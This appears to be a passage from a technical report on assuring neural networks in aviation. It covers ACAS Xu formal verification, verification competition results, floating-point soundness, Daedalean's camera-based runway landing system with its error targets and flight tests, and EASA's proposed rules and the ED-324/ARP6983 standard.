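Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on an early version of the 45 networks, with 300 ReLU units in each.

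| | Required behaviour | Networks checked | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never ranks last | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
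| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Loss of vertical separation 100 seconds away: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | Same, after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | Violated | 11 |
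| 9 | Intruder near, after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 violations of property 2, by contrast, was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory and may therefore keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. This explains why the networks did not rank "clear of conflict" first, but not why they ranked it last of the five advisories. The reason may well be sound, but the requirement was set aside only after the networks had failed it.

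A proved property can also be very narrow. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead, with the two aircraft flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. At the same altitude they would collide in less than a second, and a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The gap would shrink from 1,800 to 1,500 feet in about 0.15 seconds, and the system issues one advisory per second, so it might never issue one in that range. A network that advised "clear of conflict" here would certainly be faulty, but proving that it never does is weak evidence that it prevents collisions.

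Preventing collisions depends on a series of advisories, because each turn changes the network's next input. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that there was no proof that the 45 networks avoid a collision from every starting position. Proving this is the reachability problem described in ISO/IEC 24029. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) explain that the annual verification competition VNN-COMP mainly checks single responses of a network, while a category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, checks networks together with the systems they control.

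### Stating the operating conditions

Each property covers only part of the possible inputs, so someone has to define the full set. EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects developers to state an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component, in finer detail than the operating conditions of the complete system, but it does not prescribe a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The developers first describe the users and the intended operation, then the conditions the whole system will meet. They divide the system into functions to determine what the learned component must do. They then derive the component's ODD, with a range and a distribution for each parameter, and finally choose the network's inputs.

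The method produced a more detailed ODD for a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression than earlier work on the same task. The distributions matter because developers use the ODD to judge whether their data are complete and representative. A dataset can cover every distance and speed but contain hardly any fast intruders at close range.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines the ODD more simply, by the variables that enter the networks. It leaves out the previous advisory to keep the analysis manageable. That would be a serious omission for the 45 networks, because their behaviour depends strongly on the previous advisory, and this dependence accounts for the dispute over property 2.

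*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tries to derive an operational design domain (ODD) from data. It uses collision avoidance as a test because aviation standards already define the operating conditions, so researchers can compare the derived ODD with a known answer, which developers of most other networks don't have.

### How far verification tools now reach

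Reluplex needed about ten days of computing time for the cases it answered, not counting the five that timed out. Results from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, show how much the tools have improved. The organisers run all the tools on the same networks and properties, on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including the five that Reluplex could not finish, within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

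Image networks remain much harder to verify. One set of 200 cases used networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classify small photographs into 100 classes. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 129 of the cases with a limit of 100 seconds each. Its developers had proposed the set, after removing cases that a simpler method could prove. Another tool, NNV, scored higher by reporting that the property held in 190 cases. But α,β-CROWN had found valid counterexamples in 29, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts must have been wrong. NNV's methods include one for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

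Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs, so an assessor needs evidence about the tool as well as the network. One way to provide it is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check, which Kaulen and colleagues list as a long-term goal for the competition. The need for such checks is growing as verifiers become quicker to write. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN again took first place and that second place went to vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant.

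Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. The 2026 competition included image classifiers of this kind. In preparatory tests, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 cases and left 5 per cent undecided overall and 14 per cent for the hardest network. Training this way also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one of the networks classified 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could prove for only 35 per cent that no change of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 colour scale would cause an error. The record network described in the previous section got about 74 per cent right under the strongest known attacks on the same test. A specification that demands proof would therefore currently exclude networks that perform far better in attack tests, which seems a poor exchange for a safety function that has to recognise people.

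### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers model a network using exact real arithmetic, but the computer on the aircraft rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, a computer that works from left to right and rounds down gets 0, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it subtracted first, it would get 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not strictly apply to either.

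Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can be exploited. They searched efficiently for inputs that violated robustness claims a verifier had marked as proved, and they constructed networks designed to make another verifier give wrong results. Katz and colleagues had acknowledged the weakness in their own tool, Reluplex, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Reluplex checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects it when it grows too large. This increases confidence in the result but does not guarantee that it is correct.

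The problem arose at VNN-COMP in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules to require that a counterexample's input satisfy the specification exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary still depend on the details of the computation.

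Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier must model rounding accurately or allow for the largest error it could cause. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, state that its results on ordinary processors account for rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem using limits on how fast a network's output can change. Developers could also prove a stronger property than they need, for example that "clear of conflict" loses by some margin, if they can show that the margin exceeds any possible rounding error.

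The objection seems manageable for ACAS Xu, because the networks are small and the errors in measuring another aircraft's position are far larger than rounding errors. The objection is more serious when a developer buys a network from a supplier who might have tampered with it, or converts a verified network to lower-precision numbers so that it runs on a cheaper chip. In either case, the proof has to cover the version that will run.

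### Why a camera is harder to specify

ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can express "an intruder close ahead" as a range for each one. Engineers can also compare its outputs with a table and examine the cases where the two disagree. The table is not a perfect standard, since the networks sometimes avoided a near collision that the table did not. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, Safety Net, that guarantees the correctness of the compressed data while still saving memory.

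There is no comparable formula for a camera image. The input is a list of pixel values, and engineers cannot define "contains a pedestrian" as a range of values for particular pixels, because a pedestrian may appear anywhere in the image, at any size, in any clothing, and may be partly hidden by a parked car. If engineers could write the condition down precisely, they could program it and would hardly need a trained network.

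Verification of image networks therefore usually starts from an image that a person has labelled. The verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by a small amount. In the VNN-COMP test for object detectors, at least one of the network's boxes must still identify the same object. The proof covers only small changes to that one image, so it does not show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a different image.

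The permitted changes are also small compared with what happens to a real camera. One competition benchmark covers camera movement, which is closer to a physical disturbance than independent changes to pixels. Its example movements are 0.01 mm and 0.00025°, and vibration from a passing lorry would move the factory's robot camera by more than either.

Another approach restores inputs with a physical meaning. In one benchmark, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier treats this generator and the network that estimates distance as a single network, and checks that the estimate agrees with the distance given to the generator. This makes the requirement as easy to write as one for ACAS Xu. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and statistical testing is again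 needed to assess whether those include everything a real camera will record.

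## Finding the runway: EASA's research projects on accuracy targets

A proof about a camera image covers only small changes to that image. Developers of vision systems therefore depend on statistical tests, which require first working out how often the network may be wrong. EASA studied this problem in two projects with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight control. The first led to the report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), or CoDANN, whose example was a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. EASA called the report a first major step towards defining learning assurance. The second project ended in 2021 and used a camera system for detecting other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes that system and summarises the earlier work.

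The FAA sponsored a further study, in which Daedalean tested the landing system in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), written for Daedalean, gives the fullest account of the study. Daedalean therefore evaluated its own system, although FAA staff observed the flights.

### A development process in the shape of a W

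Aviation engineers draw conventional development as a V. They break the requirements down on the left side and test the finished parts against them on the right. CoDANN added steps for the learned component, which turn the V into a W. The developers collect and label data, choose the metrics and their target values, train candidate networks, and test the best one on data they set aside. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again. Finally, someone checks that no test data was used in training and that the data match the requirements.

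The test must be repeated because conversion changes the network. Developers usually train on graphics processors, but the aircraft may carry a custom chip. To make the network fast enough, they may store its parameters with fewer digits or remove some parameters. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after conversion.

The process also requires developers to set the targets before training. Balduzzi and colleagues derive them from the system's requirements and keep them unchanged in every experiment. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 is more lenient, since it lets developers choose a threshold after measuring a baseline.

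### How the landing system works

The landing system uses one forward-facing camera, which takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A network finds the runway in the whole image, and conventional software tracks it and cuts out a small square around it. Another network, the runway extractor, reduces this square to six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the point where its sides would meet if extended. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these numbers and the runway's width, which it looks up in a database. A filter smooths the results from one image to the next.

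This design makes the extractor's output visible. If the outline drawn on the cockpit display fits the runway and the database has the right runway width, the calculated position will be correct.

The ODD is narrow. The system has to work by day, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 km, on hard runways with clear markings. It gives guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, and the pilot or another system handles the last half-kilometre or so.

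### From a failure condition to an error per image

Setting a target for the network starts with the harm a failure could do. Balduzzi and colleagues considered wrong guidance that nobody has flagged. They class it as major when a pilot is flying, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach, and as catastrophic when an autopilot is flying, because the aircraft may hit the ground. The guidance function therefore needs DAL C with a pilot flying and DAL A with an autopilot.

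They also list the quantities that need targets, such as false detections per flight hour, the probability of missing a visible runway for more than t seconds, and the precision of the position at each stage of the approach. They do not specify t or the target values, but their frame rate and the length of an approach are enough for a worked example.

An approach lasts about 90 seconds, so the camera takes 540 images. The permitted rates below are the FAA's for large aircraft; authorities accept higher rates for small ones. The other assumptions are invented. The aircraft lands once per flight hour, and the network may account for a tenth of the permitted rate. The rest is for other causes in the fault tree, such as a wrong database entry or the crew selecting the wrong runway.

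| | Pilot flies | Autopilot flies |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted failures per flight hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Network's share, per approach | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Permitted error per image if one wrong image causes a failure | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Permitted error per image if it takes six in a row, and errors are independent | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| The same, but errors come in bursts | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

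If an error on a single image could cause a failure, the network's share of 10⁻⁶ has to cover all 540 images, which allows an error probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per image. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take 1.6 billion independent images without an error. Daedalean's annotators needed about 20 seconds per image, so labelling them would take roughly a thousand years of uninterrupted work.

A filter relaxes the target because it can ignore an isolated mistake. Suppose that the guidance becomes dangerous only after six wrong images in a row, or one second of errors. If p is the chance of an error in one image and the errors are independent, six in a row have probability p⁶. There are 535 places in the approach where such a run could begin, so

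535 × p⁶ = 10⁻⁶

which gives p = 0.035. The network could be wrong in one image out of 29, and 86 images without an error would be enough to support the claim. Going from a major failure to a catastrophic one, which is 10,000 times stricter per flight hour, lowers the permitted error per image by a factor of less than five.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, which justifies raising p to the sixth power. But successive images show almost the same scene, as they did for the robot camera. Suppose instead that after an error on one image, the network is wrong on the next nine times out of ten. Errors then come in bursts of ten images on average, and 59 per cent of bursts last for at least six. An approach contains about 54p bursts, of which 32p are long enough to be dangerous, so p must not exceed 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is about a million times stricter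 than the target under independence.

The example also assumes everyone agrees on what counts as a wrong image. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how an error in each of the six numbers changes the aircraft's estimated position, and found that the effect depends on where the aircraft is. For instance, an error in the angle between the runway's sides shifts the estimated altitude most when the aircraft is high and far away. A fixed limit in pixels or degrees would therefore be too strict at some aircraft positions and too lax at others.

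### What a filter can and cannot remove

The landing system uses a Kalman filter, which is more refined than a count of six. This standard method predicts the aircraft's position from its previous motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving less weight to more uncertain measurements. It usually assumes that measurement errors average zero and are independent from one step to the next. Under those conditions, averaging 36 measurements makes the random error six times smaller. If errors stay correlated for six seconds, those 36 measurements are little better than one. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore estimated how long the extractor's errors stay correlated, which is the right quantity to measure before claiming that filtering reduces the error.

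Averaging does not remove a constant error. On one test flight, the system slightly underestimated both its distance from the runway and its altitude because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away, so an error in the width scales every estimated distance by the same proportion. The estimated angle of descent stayed accurate because it depends only on the ratio of altitude to distance.

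The system in the second EASA project depends even more on combining images. It detects aircraft, helicopters and drones, including those without equipment to broadcast their position. Conventional software cuts each image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and a network draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a confidence value. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the system reports only after later detections confirm it. If the network then misses the object for a few images, the software extrapolates its path.

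This reduces both false alarms and misses, but it cannot help with an object that the network never detects, such as a glider against a bright cloud. Requiring more detections before reporting an aircraft also delays the warning. A specification for such a system needs to limit the delay as well as the two error rates.

### Why classical generalisation bounds are too loose

Measured errors refer to images that somebody has collected, whereas the target refers to all the images the system will meet. Learning theory connects the two with statements of this form:

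P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

E_in is the average error on the collected images, and E_out is the expected error over the whole ODD, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. The tolerance ε is the upper limit on this gap, and δ is the probability of drawing a dataset for which the gap exceeds that limit. Like the 3/n rule, this guarantee holds only if the images are drawn at random from the conditions of use.

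In one of the simplest classical results, developers choose a network from N candidates after seeing its error rate on n independent images. The gap is then at most

ε = √(ln(N/δ) / 2n)

Training searches the space of all possible parameter settings, so N is enormous. Each of the runway extractor's four networks has about 2.25 million parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, there are 2 to the power of 72 million possible networks, and ln N is about 50 million. Daedalean had 200,000 labelled real images. Even if all were independent, ε would be about 11. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound holds even for a network that is wrong every time. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 250 billion images.

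More refined classical bounds, called Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds, replace N with a measure of how flexible the family of networks is. Balduzzi and colleagues report that these, too, usually need too much data or allow a gap larger than the largest possible error. Yet large networks often generalise well in practice, so the bounds must be leaving out something important about how training selects among the candidates. Recent bounds use more information about the trained network, such as how far developers can compress it. Their limits are meaningful but weak. One guarantees about 5 per cent accuracy for an image classifier that gets 65 per cent right on validation data.

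Balduzzi and colleagues propose deriving the numerical guarantee from fresh data instead. After training, there is only one network to judge, so N is 1. With 200,000 new independent images and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a gap of 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point, however many parameters the network has. They would keep the complexity-based bounds as a check for overfitting, much as software engineers inspect a program's code as well as run it.

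Their own calculation concerns the size of the errors. They divide each error by the uncertainty that the network reported for it and assume that the results follow a normal distribution. With σ for the standard deviation of these scaled errors, the gap between the measured and the true average is at most

ε = √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. For a million test images, a cautious σ of 5 and a δ of about 10⁻⁸, the true average lies within 0.03 units of the measured one.

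The million images did not exist, because the system was still at the design stage and the project built no test set. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, "optimistically" in their word, that a test would have reproduced the validation results. They estimate that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labelling them would take a team of 20 six weeks. At 90 seconds per approach, 46 hours is about 1,850 approaches. If errors persist throughout an approach, n is closer to 1,850 than to a million, and the margin grows from 0.03 to about 0.7.

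A bound on the average error is also little evidence that a system meets a target of one in a million or less, because such a target concerns the largest errors. To estimate how often very large errors occur from the average and the spread, an assessor has to assume that errors follow a normal distribution even far from its centre. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their errors departed from a normal distribution mainly in that region.

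### Runways the network had not seen

Daedalean collected its images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States and added 30,000 computer-generated ones. The developers held back several validation sets, which differ in how closely they resemble the training data. The figures below come from one stage of training and cover one of the six outputs, the distance in the image to the near end of the runway.

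| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Errors within the reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flights as the training images | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on unfamiliar runways was about 11 times that on images from the training flights, some of which were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. A developer who split the images at random would have reported only the lower error. The last column shows that only 27 per cent of errors on new runways fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68 per cent or so expected if the reported uncertainty were right. For this output, the network was therefore far too confident on the runways where it was least accurate,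 and the Kalman filter would give bad measurements too much weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the calculation with a million images because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data, and would have skewed their later analysis of the filter. This is reasonable for demonstrating the method, but a certification exercise could omit the runway only if the ODD also excluded it.

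A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs rejects an image when the extractor's uncertainty is too high. Part of that uncertainty comes from disagreement among the extractor's four networks, which differ only in their random starting values. The developers tested the monitor on genuine runways and on false detections from earlier flights. At the chosen threshold, it accepted 96.4 per cent of the genuine runways, and 98.6 per cent of the images it accepted were genuine. It tended to reject runways that were very near, very far away or hard to see. However, false detections are only one kind of unfamiliar input, and the monitor may fail to reject an image of a new runway if the networks are too confident about it.

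Better data would address the cause of the problem, but developers need to know what is missing. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each position parameter into ten intervals, which produced 1,000 cells. About 700 of these contained at least one image. Many of the empty cells represent approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent from far off to one side. Separate checks showed too few images with poor weather, desert surroundings or runways wider than 50 metres.

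Counting cells is easy to understand, but the number of cells grows too quickly as parameters are added. Dividing eight parameters, such as the six for the aircraft's position and orientation and the two angles of the sun, into ten intervals each would give 100 million cells. Daedalean's 200,000 images could fill at most 0.2 per cent of them. Even a full grid would not show that the conditions appear in the right proportions, and the study did not test for that.

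EASA took up these questions in a follow-up project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Its stated reason was that learning from data can make a system harder to trust in critical situations. MLEAP examined methods for judging the completeness and representativeness of data, generalisation, and robustness. It applied them to transcribing air traffic control radio, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Dividing each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells, which a computer can fill from the original table in moments. No such grid exists for accents on a noisy radio channel or for the possible shapes of a dent.

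### Flight tests in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated the landing system on 31 March 2021, with a camera under the wing of a Cessna 182. Two flights included eighteen approaches, to runways both in and outside the training data. The FAA observers were asked to note whether the outline on the display fitted the runway, when the system found the runway, and whether the guidance was reasonable. Afterwards the company compared the guidance with GPS, which it assumed to be accurate to 10 metres. The tests did not cover the OOD monitor, which was not yet ready.

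On the first approach, to a familiar runway in clear weather, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. When the pilot deliberately turned sharply, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and Daedalean expected faster hardware to make such losses very unlikely.

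One unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach had another runway parallel to it. The system worked on two of the four approaches there. On the other two, it detected the parallel runway first, could not determine which runway was correct, and gave no guidance because its uncertainty was too high. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. On the second flight, it performed well with the sun glaring into the camera, again at a runway it had not seen. As dusk fell, it detected the runway later and later, and on the final landing it did not detect it at all. That landing was well outside the ODD, but FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway when the system could not.

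Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The flights support this conclusion for a prototype, but they provide little evidence about failure rates. Even eighteen perfect approaches would leave a 95 per cent upper bound of about 15 per cent on the failure rate. The flights were mainly useful for revealing causes of failure, such as the parallel runway and the wrong width, which the developers then included in the safety analysis.

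EASA later used the landing system as a worked example in its guidance for developers. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) has since returned to the most demanding case, DAL A, using Overarching Properties, a framework in which the applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system behaves as intended, and that anything else it does is harmless. Such an argument can combine evidence from design, monitoring and tests, which helps at that level because testing the network alone would need billions of images.

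## Aviation rules: EASA's proposed specifications and ED-324/ARP6983

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, and its rules were still proposals in September 2026. A manufacturer certifying an aircraft system that contains a neural network therefore works from unfinished texts: EASA's Concept Papers, the specifications it proposed in November 2025, and the draft of an industry standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. All of them build on learning assurance.

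### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance as all the planned work that shows, "at an adequate level of confidence", that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote this definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, which compares European and American policy. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as future applicants. The definition gives no values for "adequate", "specified" or "sufficient", so somebody still has to set them.

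Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a cockpit camera that reads taxiway signs and warns pilots who are about to take a wrong turn. The example is realistic because *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a runway sign classifier that its developers describe as certifiable at DAL C.

The manufacturer starts with requirements for the whole system and allocates some of them to the network. It also defines the network's ODD, which here includes the types of sign, their distance and angle, the light, the weather and the camera's height. Werner and colleagues explain that EASA expects this ODD to be the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data. If the ODD omits signs half covered by snow, the dataset will probably omit them too, and no later test will reveal the gap.

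In the next step, data management, the developers collect and label images, then divide them into sets for training, validation and testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise objectives DM-07 and DM-08 as requiring developers to define data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and to verify the data against that definition. A dataset can be complete without being representative. For example, a dataset with a few pictures of every sign in every kind of weather is complete, but if a third of the pictures show snow, it does not represent the conditions met by an airline that flies mostly around the Mediterranean.

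According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), DM-08 and another objective, LM-16, also require evidence that the verification is complete and leaves no safety gaps within the ODD. EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into hypercubes and checking data density and network stability in each. Balduzzi and colleagues counted the same cells for the landing system, and the number of hypercubes grows just as fast when the ODD has many parameters.

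The developers then choose a type of network, a training procedure and performance metrics, and train the network. They must identify the hardware and software they used for training. If they want certification credit for these tools, objective LM-03 also requires them to qualify the tools, meaning show that they are reliable enough. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate the evidence on the finished network. This is sensible, because a faulty training tool does no harm if thorough tests of the network would expose the fault.

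Developers verify the trained network by measuring its performance on independent data that reflect the operating conditions. Under Objective LM-04, they should also provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis, and EASA's MLEAP project looked for practical methods. One such method could be to calculate a bound from fresh test data, as Balduzzi and colleagues proposed for the landing system.

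The robustness evidence has two parts. The first covers robustness to small perturbations and noise, which ISO/IEC 24029 calls stability. For example, the camera should still read the same letter on the sign if a few pixels change. The second covers adverse or abnormal situations, such as a cracked lens or low sun directly behind the sign. Some loss of performance may be unavoidable in these situations, and the developers have to show that it stays tolerable.

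After that, the developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. Objective LM-06 requires them to document every transformation and show that it has not degraded the network's behaviour. They then verify the converted version, which EASA calls the inference model. If the manufacturer later moves it to a different processor, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, and an impact analysis is needed to determine which objectives the manufacturer must meet again.

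Finally, people independent of the developers verify the data and the learning process as a whole, for instance by checking whether test images leaked into the training set. EASA places this step between verifying the inference model and checking that the component meets its allocated requirements. Configuration management and quality assurance support the whole process. An auditor should be able to trace any version of the network back through its training runs to the raw images, so that if the camera misreads a sign in service, the manufacturer can find the data that caused the fault.

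Engineers draw the W in different ways, but the work is the same in the two versions here. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running networks, puts design and validation in the first V and implementation on the target hardware in the second. Bezzecchi and colleagues put conventional system development in an upper V and the data and training in a lower one.

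### From Concept Papers to proposed specifications

Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, applies the process above to Level 1 AI, which assists a human, and Level 2 AI, which works with a human as a team. EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. It can still affect individual projects, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how a particular project will deal with a novel issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had already done this with several manufacturers and suppliers, and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025.

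In the next stage, formal rulemaking, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications address the requirements for high-risk AI in the EU AI Act, whose Article 108 links that law to aviation legislation. EASA says it aims to support AI in the aviation domains named in that article and to build a framework that other domains can adopt later.

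The proposal has two parts, an explanatory note and the draft itself, which EASA abbreviates as DS.AI. The draft includes guidance material and acceptable means of compliance, which are methods the authority already recognises as sufficient. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, an article for the aviation training industry, reports that the draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, developers give the network the correct answer for each example, while in unsupervised learning they train it to find patterns without such answers.

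Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across all aviation sectors, and describes its requirements as independent of technology. The same requirements can therefore apply to a cockpit camera and an air traffic control tool. They are unlikely to include accuracy figures, because a miss rate suitable for detecting debris on a runway has no meaning for software that predicts an aircraft's climb rate.

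AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but EASA kept it open for four months, until 10 March 2026. The second proposal would apply the general framework to individual domains. The rulemaking task's terms of reference list the regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, drone traffic and ground equipment, among others, and all related certification specifications.

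Halldale reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. At the end of May, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, its list of drafts for public consultation, did not include it. In September, EASA (2026) summarised its work on AI for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and mentioned only the first proposal. EASA consults on some drafts only with member states and selected parties, so work on the second may be further along than the public list shows. Until the second proposal is published, manufacturers can see what EASA requires of AI in general but not how those requirements will fit into existing rules, such as those for large aeroplanes.

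EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human may be at a remote location or absent from the operation.

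Reinforcement learning will be hard to fit into the W-shaped process. In the process's data steps, developers collect, label and check examples before training starts. A reinforcement learner produces its own examples as it acts, and the situations it encounters change with its behaviour. Developers can still test the finished network on scenarios they choose, but they can't compare the training data with the ODD before training. They would need another way to show that the learner explored enough of the ODD.

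### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Aviation authorities commonly leave the details of compliance to industry committees, as they did with DO-178C. EUROCAE, the European body that develops aviation standards, explains in its work programme for 2026 that industry and the committees in effect write the acceptable means of compliance (EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's main product, ED-324/ARP6983, will cover both airborne equipment and air traffic systems on the ground.

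The standard introduces the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to an FAA meeting, defines a constituent as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single entity for assurance. It may contain several pieces of hardware and software, or be a small part of one program. In the landing system, the constituent could include the runway extractor's four networks and the software that prepares the image for them. The Kalman filter and the cockpit display would be outside it.

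Developers follow the new learning process only inside the boundary, and they then implement the result using established software and hardware practice. The existing standards for systems, software and hardware apply unchanged everywhere else. The committee wanted to close a gap without disturbing the standards that already work.

Issue 1 of the standard covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. The network cannot adapt in flight, so the assessors examine the same version that flies. Issue 1 also applies only if the hazard assessment produces a level no higher than DAL C, or the equivalent grades for air traffic systems, AL 3 and SWAL 2.

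In the committee's view, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which record known defects. The same presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network that misreads an occasional sign can therefore be correct if its errors stay within the agreed limits, so the judgement depends on where those limits are set.

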